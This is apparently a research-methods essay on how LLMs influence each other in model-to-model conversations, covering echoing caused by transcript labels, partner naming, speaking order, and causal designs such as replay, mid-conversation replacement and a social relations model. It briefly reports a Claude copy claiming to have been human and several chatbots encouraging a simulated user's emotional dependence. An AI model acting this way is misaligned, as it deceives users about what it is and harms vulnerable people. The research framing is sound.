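Luo and Laban's main hypothesis is that the labels in a shared transcript cause this. If both agents read the same transcript with the same labels, those labels can fit only one agent's point of view. The other agent may find its partner's words where it expects its own, and continue in its partner's role. They also suggest that training pulls every model back towards being an assistant, and that a feedback loop forms when one agent's slip becomes an example for the other.

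The fix stores who wrote each message, then shows each agent its own messages as "self" and the other agent's as "partner". The words and their order stay the same. The table shows how often human annotators found echoing without the fix, for all nine combinations of three models.

| Client | GPT-4o mini as responder | DeepSeek V3.2 as responder | Qwen-Plus as responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
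| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

With the fix, the annotators found no echoing in any combination. A language-model judge still flagged between 3% and 24% of the conversations, but the annotators rejected all of those cases.

The table also shows why roles need to be swapped. With GPT-4o mini as the client and DeepSeek as the responder, 63% of conversations contained echoing, compared with only 12% when they swapped roles. Averaged over responders, the rate was 67% with GPT-4o mini as the client, 26% with DeepSeek and 20% with Qwen. Averaged over clients, the responder's model made much less difference (33 to 46%). GPT-4o mini's apparent tendency to follow largely disappeared when it had the other role, and entirely when the labels changed, so testing it only as a client could wrongly suggest that it is a natural follower. However, the score counts echoing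 by either agent, so it doesn't show who echoed whom.

Correct labels don't always prevent echoing. Shekkizhar and colleagues' agents already had separate histories, with their own messages labelled "assistant", and many still echoed. Perhaps the label "partner" prevents echoing better than "user", or negotiations cause more confusion than requests for advice. The direct test would be to run the same pair three times: with a shared transcript, with separate transcripts labelled "assistant" and "user", and with separate transcripts labelled "self" and "partner".

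The fix had a smaller effect on how clients described themselves. Luo and Laban asked clients about their values, how they coped with stress and what motivated them, both before and during conversations between copies of the same model. They measured how far the later answers moved from the first ones, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means unrelated. The fix reduced this drift by 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and the question. Correct labels may therefore help keep an agent in its role but do little to keep its personality constant.

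Changing the responder also affected what the client wrote. When GPT-4o mini played a client with the same personality, its messages varied little from run to run with a copy of itself as the responder (an average distance of 0.09), but much more with DeepSeek (0.34). DeepSeek and Qwen clients also varied most with DeepSeek as the responder. This greater variety doesn't mean that the clients became more like DeepSeek.

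### When one model plays the user

In the February 2026 experiment, one copy of a model was asked to play a human user, which should have made the exchange more like an ordinary chat and so less likely to get stuck. The Grok 4.1 Fast conversation began normally, then piled up hobbies, from fantasy football to synthwave. Claude found creative ways to leave, such as pretending to close the browser tab.

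The user role changed what Grok wrote about, but it's less clear that it prevented repetition, because the files compressed only somewhat less than those from ordinary self-play. The user and the assistant were copies of one model, so we can't tell from this test whether the model playing the user leads. Testing that would require conversations between Grok and Claude in which they take turns playing the user.

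A reader raised a different problem with the Opus 4.5 conversations. The copies seemed to treat each other as AIs from the start, although the stated system prompt was only "You are a helpful assistant". The reader suspected that the researcher had accidentally used another prompt that was in the code but supposedly switched off. The published replies don't establish which prompt was used. If the prompt told the copies they were talking to another AI, a theme such as machine consciousness could have come from the prompt.

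One of these copies later wrote that it had been "the human on the other side" all along. Its message began with the marker that opens a human's turn in Claude's chat format, so the reader thought the model had continued the transcript as the next speaker. When the researcher asked whether it had been human, it said yes, but when he asked it to answer directly, it said it was Claude. The reader added that without a prompt explaining the situation, Sonnet and Haiku models often struggle to accept that they are talking to another Claude.

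### Do models recognise their partners?

In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed models a single response and asked which of five model families had written it. Models were best at recognizing their own family. They identified the correct family for 33.8% of responses from models released before the guessing model's training data ended, but only 14.9% of responses from newer models. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

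Even when models seem to recognise their own family, they may partly be guessing it out of habit. On maths problems, GPT models scored 0.37 at recognising GPT responses on F1, which combines the share of GPT responses they identified with the share of their "GPT" answers that were right. Two of the nine models tested were GPT models, so a program that always answered "GPT" would identify every GPT response and be right two times in nine, scoring 2 × 1 × 0.22 / (1 + 0.22), or 0.36.

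Most models got better at guessing their partner's identity after up to three exchanges in which they couldn't ask about it directly, but GPT and Claude models didn't improve consistently. The models often still couldn't identify an unnamed partner. They date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

#### What a name changes

Naming the partner can change a model's behaviour before the partner has written anything. Choi and colleagues told one model to explain maths problems to another without giving away the answer. When the prompt named the solver instead of calling it "another agent", weaker solvers' accuracy rose by up to 10%. In a problem about three dice, OpenAI's o4-mini worked out the probability as 6/216 for Mistral 7B, a weak model, despite the instruction, but left the last steps undone for an unnamed solver.

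Models also adjusted to a named judge. In most pairings, the judge preferred answers from a model that knew who would be judging. When DeepSeek knew it would judge its own answers, however, the informed versions won only 0.63 times as often as the uninformed ones.

Long and Teplica's game separates the effect of the partner's name from the effect of the partner more cleanly, because it used false names. GPT-4o, for example, always played against Claude Sonnet 4, but in some games Long and Teplica told each model in its prompt that it was playing against itself. In each of 20 rounds, a model could put up to 10 points into a shared pot. The false name raised or lowered average contributions by as much as 4.2 points, depending on whether the prompts encouraged cooperation or selfishness.

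Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name each round, and stopped asking for reasoning. The largest change was then 1.3 points, so an effect of naming can depend a good deal on how the prompt introduces the name and how often it repeats it.

### Speaking first and speaking longest

The first speaker can choose the subject, and everyone else reads its choice before replying. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) measured the effect of speaking order in teams of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, which discussed multiple-choice questions for four rounds and then voted. When the stronger and weaker models had answered differently on their own and the team chose one of those answers, it chose the stronger model's 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last.

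The stronger model therefore prevailed about 69% of the time on average, and its place in the order moved that figure up or down by about 10 points. Testing only the second order would have made the two sides look almost equally influential. The two weaker copies could also outvote the stronger model, so the order effect might differ in a conversation between two models.

In other tasks, the first speaker's influence fades or brings no benefit. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. All three leaned right in the early rounds when the Republican opened and left when the Democrat did, but by the closing remarks it made little difference whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened. In *CalBench* (2026), where agents arranged meetings, the first speaker often anchored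 the negotiation and gave away more private information, but its final schedule was no better or worse.

Assigned status also seems to matter most early. In Vijjini and colleagues' role-play conversations, persuasion scores were highest at the start for all models. For Llama 3.1 8B, when the lower-status speaker opened, scores fell from 20.5 at turn 5 to 18.9 at turn 15. These effects may therefore be weaker at the end of a conversation than in early messages. An open-ended chat could differ, because an early choice of subject can last for the whole conversation.

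Differences in message length could also make one model falsely appear to lead. If A writes 300 words per turn and B writes 100, A writes three-quarters of the conversation, so B could drift towards A's style even if that style would have no more influence than B's at equal length.

The best available evidence suggests that longer messages do not in themselves give a model more influence. Xu and colleagues prompted some agents to be extraverted, which made their messages longer, and others to be introverted, which made them shorter. Each prompt reduced the influence of the side that received it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Prompting the stronger model to be less agreeable raised its influence by 9.6 points, though agreeableness had no consistent effect on length. These results concern answers to exam questions, and a large amount of text could still affect a partner's style.

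### Controls for position

A researcher can separate a model's own influence from the effects of role and speaking order by running each pair in four versions, so that each model speaks first and second in each role. If A leads by 0.4 when it opens and B leads by 0.4 when B opens, the average lead is zero and the leads come from speaking first. If A leads by 0.5 when it opens and by 0.1 when it doesn't, A's own lead is 0.3 and speaking first adds 0.2. Comparisons with self-play should also match role and speaking order. In the supporter-and-opponent debates run by Ko and Geiping, A's last message as a supporter should be compared with the last message of the copy that supported the topic in self-play.

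Equalising length is harder, because a word limit can also remove the habits the researcher wants to study. One option is to let both models write freely but shorten what each partner sees to the same number of words. If A's lead then disappears, that would suggest length was the cause, although the cuts might also have removed A's most influential sentences. Cutting from the beginning in some runs and from the end in others would help to check this.

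Both models should have the same system prompt, word for word, in self-play and in mixed pairings. If the task requires different roles, the models should swap prompts between runs. If the lead moves with the prompt, the prompt caused it. An easy test for the disputed Opus 4.5 conversations is to run them again with the plain prompt, and then with one that says both speakers are AIs. If consciousness comes up only in the second set, the prompt introduced it rather than the partner.

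A test of naming needs at least three versions of the prompt, giving the partner no name, its true name or a false one. The most informative case is a model that talks to its own copy while the prompt says its partner is another model, A. If it moves as far towards A's usual style as it does when it really talks to A, the name alone is enough to produce the effect. If it moves only when it really talks to A, whether or not the prompt names A, then A's messages are the better explanation. Each version should use several phrasings, because the effect in the sharing game shrank so much with new wording.

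Finally, researchers should use several openings, none of which favours either model. A reader of the February experiment found all five of its openings, such as "Explore freely", vaguely "hippie-ish", and suggested a clinical one that describes a test of what models write when they reply to each other in a loop. A theme that appears only after the friendly openings probably comes from those openings. If model A leads after some neutral openings and model B leads after others, neither leads in general, and researchers should report the result for each opening instead of one average.

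Two orders, two roles, three ways of naming and five openings already make 60 versions for each pair of models. A researcher who can't run them all can pick one at random for each run, so that no model always gets the same position.

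## How could an experiment show that one partner caused the change?

Ko and Geiping write that their comparison of self-play with mixed pairings "isolates cross-model interaction effects under a fixed debate protocol". That is fair for the overall effect of replacing one partner with another. But the researcher chooses only the partner. The models write the messages, and every message after the first depends on earlier ones, so the comparison can't show which messages mattered. Endpoints also can't show which model moved first.

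Suppose model B ends in spiritual talk with model A but not with a copy of itself. A's opening question about consciousness might have been enough to cause this, or A might have had to return to the subject every few turns. Replacing the copy with A also removes the copy's influence, which might have kept B talking about practical plans. If B turns spiritual with every partner except its copy, the change may be due more to the copy's absence than to anything A did.

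In four other designs, the researcher controls more than the choice of partner. The table shows what each explanation predicts when A and B have become more alike.

| Design | One-sided pull by A | Mutual accommodation | Common tendency | New joint state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace A midway, or B in other runs | Only replacing A changes the other model's path | Replacing either changes the other's path | The remaining model carries on as before | The state fades whichever model leaves |
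| Replay A's usual messages to B | B ends as close to A as in a live conversation | B moves towards A, but a wider gap remains | B ends where it would with any messages | The state doesn't appear |
| Change A's prompt or training, or B's in other runs | Only changing A also changes the other | Changing either also changes the other | Only the changed model differs | Changing either can end the state |
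| Compare each turn with re-paired conversations | A's messages predict B's next change better than re-paired ones do, but not the reverse | Both models' messages do | Neither model's messages do | Both do, and the models leave the line between their usual endpoints |

### Replacing a speaker midway

A researcher can replace A after turn 10 by sending A's transcript to another model, C, from then on. In a comparison run, A continues from the same ten turns, so chance events in the opening can't explain a later difference between the runs. If B returns to its earlier behaviour after the switch, A's continued presence mattered. If B keeps moving towards A's usual endpoint, either the early messages were enough to cause the change or B would have moved that way without A.

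The difficulty is that C inherits ten messages that A wrote, labelled as C's own. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, show that inherited messages can change a model's performance in the first answer it writes. They had one model write every answer in a conversation except the last, which another model wrote, and tried all pairings of nine models. In a test where models had to follow instructions that accumulated over three turns, the switch changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. The 13-point gain occurred when GPT-5 nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

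Habits also carry over when one model replaces another. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through series of shopping, travel-planning and search tasks. They scored each habit on a scale like the one alpha uses for endpoints, where 0 is the new model's usual level and 1 is the old model's. When Qwen3.5 27B took over a shopping series from the much smaller Qwen3.5 4B, it mentioned checking its work almost as rarely as the small model did.

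C will therefore probably continue some of A's style, and the swap will understate how much B depended on A. Giving C a summary of A's side while B keeps the full transcript could reduce this problem, since Choi and colleagues found that summaries carried over fewer habits. But summaries can also lose useful content. When the small Qwen model took over from the large one, it completed 28.6% of the remaining tasks with the full history and 14.7% with a summary.

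In both studies, the new model took over the assistant's side of the conversation, and the tasks came from a test. The studies show that models adopt habits from earlier turns that look like their own, which is different from following a partner.

### Replaying recorded messages

In a replay, a researcher records A's messages in self-play and sends them to several models in the same order, regardless of their replies. Every model receives the same messages, so any differences between their replies come from the models themselves or from chance. A recording can't respond to the other model, so replay removes mutual accommodation. Comparing a replay with a live conversation can therefore show whether A was adapting too.

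Suppose A starts at 0 and B at 10, and neither drifts by itself. In one case, only B moves, closing 40% of the gap each round. In the other, both models move and each closes 20%. After three rounds:

| Who adapts | Gap in live conversation | Gap in replay | B's movement, live | B's movement in replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only B | 2.2 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Both | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

The gap between the models is the same at the end of the live conversations but differs at the end of the replays. When both models adapt, B also moves further in the replay than in the live conversation, because A no longer moves toward it. A researcher who measured only B might conclude that the recording influenced B more than the live model did.

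A recorded message may also make no sense as a reply, for example if it thanks B for a story B never told. B might then change in response to the mismatch. Replaying messages from another copy of B gives a baseline with the same problem.

#### One coding session, 23 models

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) held a long transcript fixed and varied the model that read it. The transcript came from a real 1,242-turn coding session between a person and Claude. At 12 points, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the tested model questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and discarded the copy so that the questions couldn't affect later measurements.

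A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3 on how closely they kept to a typical assistant's manner, such as denying any preferences. For 17 of 23 models, the average score was at least 0.30 points lower after the coding session than after meaningless filler of the same length. In a later test, the score fell by 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and hardly at all for GPT-6.

The same text can therefore affect models very differently. But the study provides little evidence about partners, because the tested models took over Claude's side of the session and the other speaker was human. Shuffled or unrelated sessions had comparable effects, so the shift didn't depend on the particular course of the conversation. Sessions from Claude Code shifted the same model about twice as much as sessions from OpenAI's Codex. The difference might come from which model wrote them, but the people and tasks also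 differed.

Ding and colleagues didn't test how far each model would drift in a session it had written itself. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Five judge models scored the larger collection of 57 sessions, and their scores differed even on whether the average change was a rise or a fall, though they broadly agreed on which models changed most.

### Changing only one speaker

A researcher can also keep both models and change how one of them behaves. Suppose the researcher instructs A not to discuss consciousness, and the share of A's messages on the subject falls from 80% to 20% while B's share falls from 70% to 40%. B never received the instruction, so the drop in its share must have come through A's messages. The researcher then gives the same instruction to B alone to test for influence in the other direction.

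The instruction might also make A's messages shorter or colder, and B might be reacting to that. A control instruction of similar length, such as one not to discuss food, helps rule this out. Fine-tuning A to avoid the subject would keep the prompt the same, but it could change A's other behavior.

#### A user who grows attached

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) varied one speaker's instructions in 800 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 played users such as Ray, a 58-year-old widower, talking to eight models from four companies for up to 12 turns. In some conversations, the researchers instructed Claude to treat the chatbot more and more as a person, grow attached to it and depend on it. In the control conversations, they instructed it to avoid all three.

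Judges scored from 0 to 3 how much each reply encouraged this behaviour. With all three kinds of pressure, the score rose significantly for six models, by between 0.24 for GPT-5 and 0.85 for Gemini 3 Flash. The scores of the two Claude models rose by only 0.02 and 0.04, which could be chance.

The user's instructions clearly affected the replies of most of the models. But a chatbot can hardly encourage an attachment that nobody has expressed, so some of the rise may be an immediate reaction to a new subject rather than a gradual change in the model. After the fixed opening, Claude also responded to what each model wrote, so the models received different messages, and one that pushed back faced different pressure from one that agreed.

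Claude's instructions also required the user's underlying behaviour to stay the same, which largely rules out mutual accommodation. Singh and colleagues used only one model as the user, so it's unclear whether the two Claude models would resist a user played by Grok equally well.

#### Intervening inside the model

Some interventions change a model's internal activity directly, without changing its prompt or training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in models' internal activity that separates their usual assistant character from characters such as ghosts and bards. Whenever a model's activity moved past a set limit away from the assistant end, they pushed it back to that limit. This cut harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

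Applying the same technique to only one of two models in a conversation, A or B, could test which one drives a drift into mystical language. If limiting A keeps B practical, but limiting B doesn't stop A's drift, the influence runs mainly from A to B. The technique requires access to the model's internals, so it would work for open models such as Qwen and Llama but not for a model available only through a company's servers.

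### Following the conversation turn by turn

Lu and colleagues also tracked where three models stood along this axis while GPT-5, Kimi K2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user for up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding. They drifted away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or the nature of AI, whichever model played the user.

The text of the latest user message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in a model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than where the model was before. However, the analysis combined conversations on all subjects, so a message about debugging may predict a position near the assistant end only because it shows that the conversation is about code.

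The user's messages also depended on the model's replies, as Lu and colleagues point out. "You're still hedging" puts pressure on the model but also responds to something the model wrote. The study tracked only one speaker's internal state, so it shows that models drift in some conversations with other models, but not which speaker changed first.

Tracking when each model changes would help, but the one that changes first isn't necessarily the cause. Suppose model A starts thanking its partner at turn 8 of every conversation and model B at turn 10. A will seem to lead even if neither influences the other. Researchers can check for this by re-pairing B's messages with A's messages from the same turns of another conversation. If A's messages from the other conversation predict B's thanks equally well, each model is only changing at its usual turn.

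A second check compares B's changes with A's messages from the same conversation, shifted by, say, five turns. If B is reacting to A, its next change should usually fit the message it has just read better than the shifted one. A slow trend shared by both models would make the two messages fit almost equally well.

#### When random variation looks like a response

The game that Okada and colleagues studied shows why such checks matter. Leaving out the effect of predator attacks, their equation for each player's choices was:

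next change = b₁ × (own choice − partner's choice) + b₂ × partner's last change

For people, b₁ was −0.37 and b₂ was −0.15. The models' values were close to zero, so people seemed to adjust to each other much more than the models did.

But both numbers can be negative even if neither player influences the other. A player who happens to choose an unusually high location is likely to be above their partner, and will probably choose a lower one next time anyway. If both players choose at random around the same average, b₁ is −0.67 and b₂ is −0.33. If their averages differ and their choices vary little, both numbers are closer to zero, for example about −0.09 and −0.04 when the squared difference between the averages is ten times the variance of each player's choices.

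The contrast between people and models may therefore partly reflect a difference in how much their choices vary. Okada and colleagues suggest that the assigned personas made the models more predictable than people. Repeating the calculation with partners taken from other pairs would show how much of each value comes from random variation.

#### Re-pairing that does find adaptation

Re-pairing showed little sign of influence in the shape-description game with copies of GPT-5, but it can reveal influence in other conversations. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, gave GPT-4o 17 personas with different writing styles and paired each with every other. All the pairs discussed what makes a good day. They checked whether the grammatical structures one speaker used in the second half of a conversation had appeared in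 the partner's first half, then repeated the check with a speaker from an unrelated conversation in the partner's place.

For a structure of average frequency, the odds of a match were about 22% higher within the same conversation, compared with about 26% higher in human telephone calls. Since every pair had the same topic, topic alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

Kandra and colleagues then ran 520 conversations between one pair of personas and found that their grammar became steadily more similar. That result is weaker evidence of influence, because both personas may have returned to GPT-4o's ordinary style. The test also doesn't show which persona adapted more, but counting matches separately for each speaker would.

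### Separating pull from yielding

These designs examine one pair at a time. In a round robin, a researcher can separate attraction from yielding with the social relations model, a method from psychology that David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed in the late 1970s. Applied to movement in conversations, it is:

A's movement towards B = group average + A's readiness to move + B's pull + what is peculiar to A with B + chance

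Psychologists call the three middle parts the actor, partner and relationship effects. Here is an invented round robin of four models. Each number is a model's alpha minus the null baseline.

| Model that moves | With A | With B | With C | With D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.65 | – | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.35 | – | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.50 | – | 0.53 |
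| Average movement towards this partner | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

The row averages are slightly misleading. A's is 0.25 below the group average, but A is also the only model that never has to face A, the strongest attractor. With four models, the correction for these missing cells is:

readiness to move = 9/8 × row average + 3/8 × column average − 3/2 × group average

For pull, the row and column averages change places. The results are:

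| Model | Readiness to move | Pull on partners |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| B | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D | +0.10 | −0.10 |

A's dominance score is 0.50 higher than B's (0.65 − 0.15). Of this difference, 0.30 arises because B moves more readily than A, and 0.20 because A has the stronger pull. The dominance score alone couldn't show this split.

These effects predict that B will move 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.00 = 0.50 of the way towards C. B actually moves 0.60, so the extra 0.10 is either specific to the pairing of B with C or due to chance. Kenny explains in *Mathematics of the SRM* that only repeated measurements can separate the two. If the extra 0.10 appears in two independent sets of conversations, it probably comes from the pairing.

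The model also includes two kinds of reciprocity. The first is the relationship between how easily a language model yields and how strongly it pulls its partners. In the invented table this relationship is strongly negative, because A pulls hard and yields little. The second is whether B moves unusually far towards C when C also moves unusually far towards B, which would be mutual accommodation specific to that pair.

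Researchers often report how much of the variation each part explains. In an example about who asks whom for advice at work, *Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model* (2019) attributes 23% to the person asking, 43% to the person asked and 34% to the particular pair. Such percentages normally describe the population that the people were sampled from. Six popular chatbots aren't a random sample of a larger population, so their individual scores would be more useful than these percentages.

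Khraishi and colleagues used a similar split for their model switches. The average effects of the earlier and later models explained about 70% of the variation in one test and 74% in the other. A model's effect on the models that took over from it was moderately consistent between the tests (a correlation of about 0.6), but its sensitivity to inherited text was not (0.2). The telephone study found a similar pattern in people, with consistent leaders but not consistent followers, although Khraishi and colleagues measured changes in test scores, not style.

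### A complete design

An experiment that combines these methods could use six models with clearly different self-play endpoints and 20 neutral openings. Each model would get the same system prompt and write 20 messages.

| Part | Combinations | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 6 models × 20 openings × 4 runs | 480 |
| Round robin | 15 pairs × 20 openings × 2 speaking orders × 2 runs | 1,200 |
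| Tests of cause | 3 pairs × 10 openings × 2 speaking orders × 10 versions | 600 |

The self-play runs show where each model's conversations with itself usually end. Because there are several, they also provide the null baseline. Running each mixed conversation twice allows re-pairing and helps separate pair-specific effects from chance.

The round robin's first ten openings are for choosing three pairs: one with a clear leader, one that converges without a leader, and one that hardly converges. The tests of cause use the other ten openings, so a lead that appeared by luck in the first set has no advantage in the second. The ten versions are five changes, each made to one model and then to the other:

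- Another model replaces it after ten turns.
- Its recorded self-play messages replace it from the start.
- Recorded messages from its partner's own copy replace it, as a baseline for the replay.
- Its prompt forbids its usual theme.
- Its prompt forbids an unrelated theme.

The main outcome, chosen before the first conversation, is the corrected alpha of each model's last message. A second outcome is the share of messages on each model's usual theme, counted with a fixed word list. Any questionnaire is given in a copy of the conversation that is then discarded, as in the coding-session study. The plan should also state how large a lead must be to count.

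Researchers who use a judge model for any scoring should choose it in advance and check its scores against human ratings. Singh and colleagues used two judges whose overall scores correlated at 0.80. In 10 of 24 planned comparisons, the judges still disagreed on whether the effect was significant, and in 7 of those 10 they disagreed on its direction.

The analysis should treat each conversation, not each message, as the unit, because messages in the same conversation depend on each other. If any two messages in a conversation have a correlation of 0.5, 20 of them carry about as much information as two independent messages (20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9). A researcher who treated 1,000 messages from 50 such conversations as independent would overstate the effective sample size about tenfold.

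Each model therefore gets one score per conversation. To calculate the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly draw a random set of openings. They keep all conversations with the same opening together because those conversations also share self-play endpoints.

The strongest evidence that A draws B into spiritual talk would be agreement between the tests. B would move away from such talk when another model replaced A, and would end up about as close to A's messages when they were recorded as when A was live. Forbidding the theme to A would reduce it in B's messages, while forbidding it to B would hardly affect A's. If B followed the live model but not the recording, A's replies to B probably mattered. The researchers could then find out when they mattered by replaying A's messages up to turn 5, 10 or 15 before letting A respond live.
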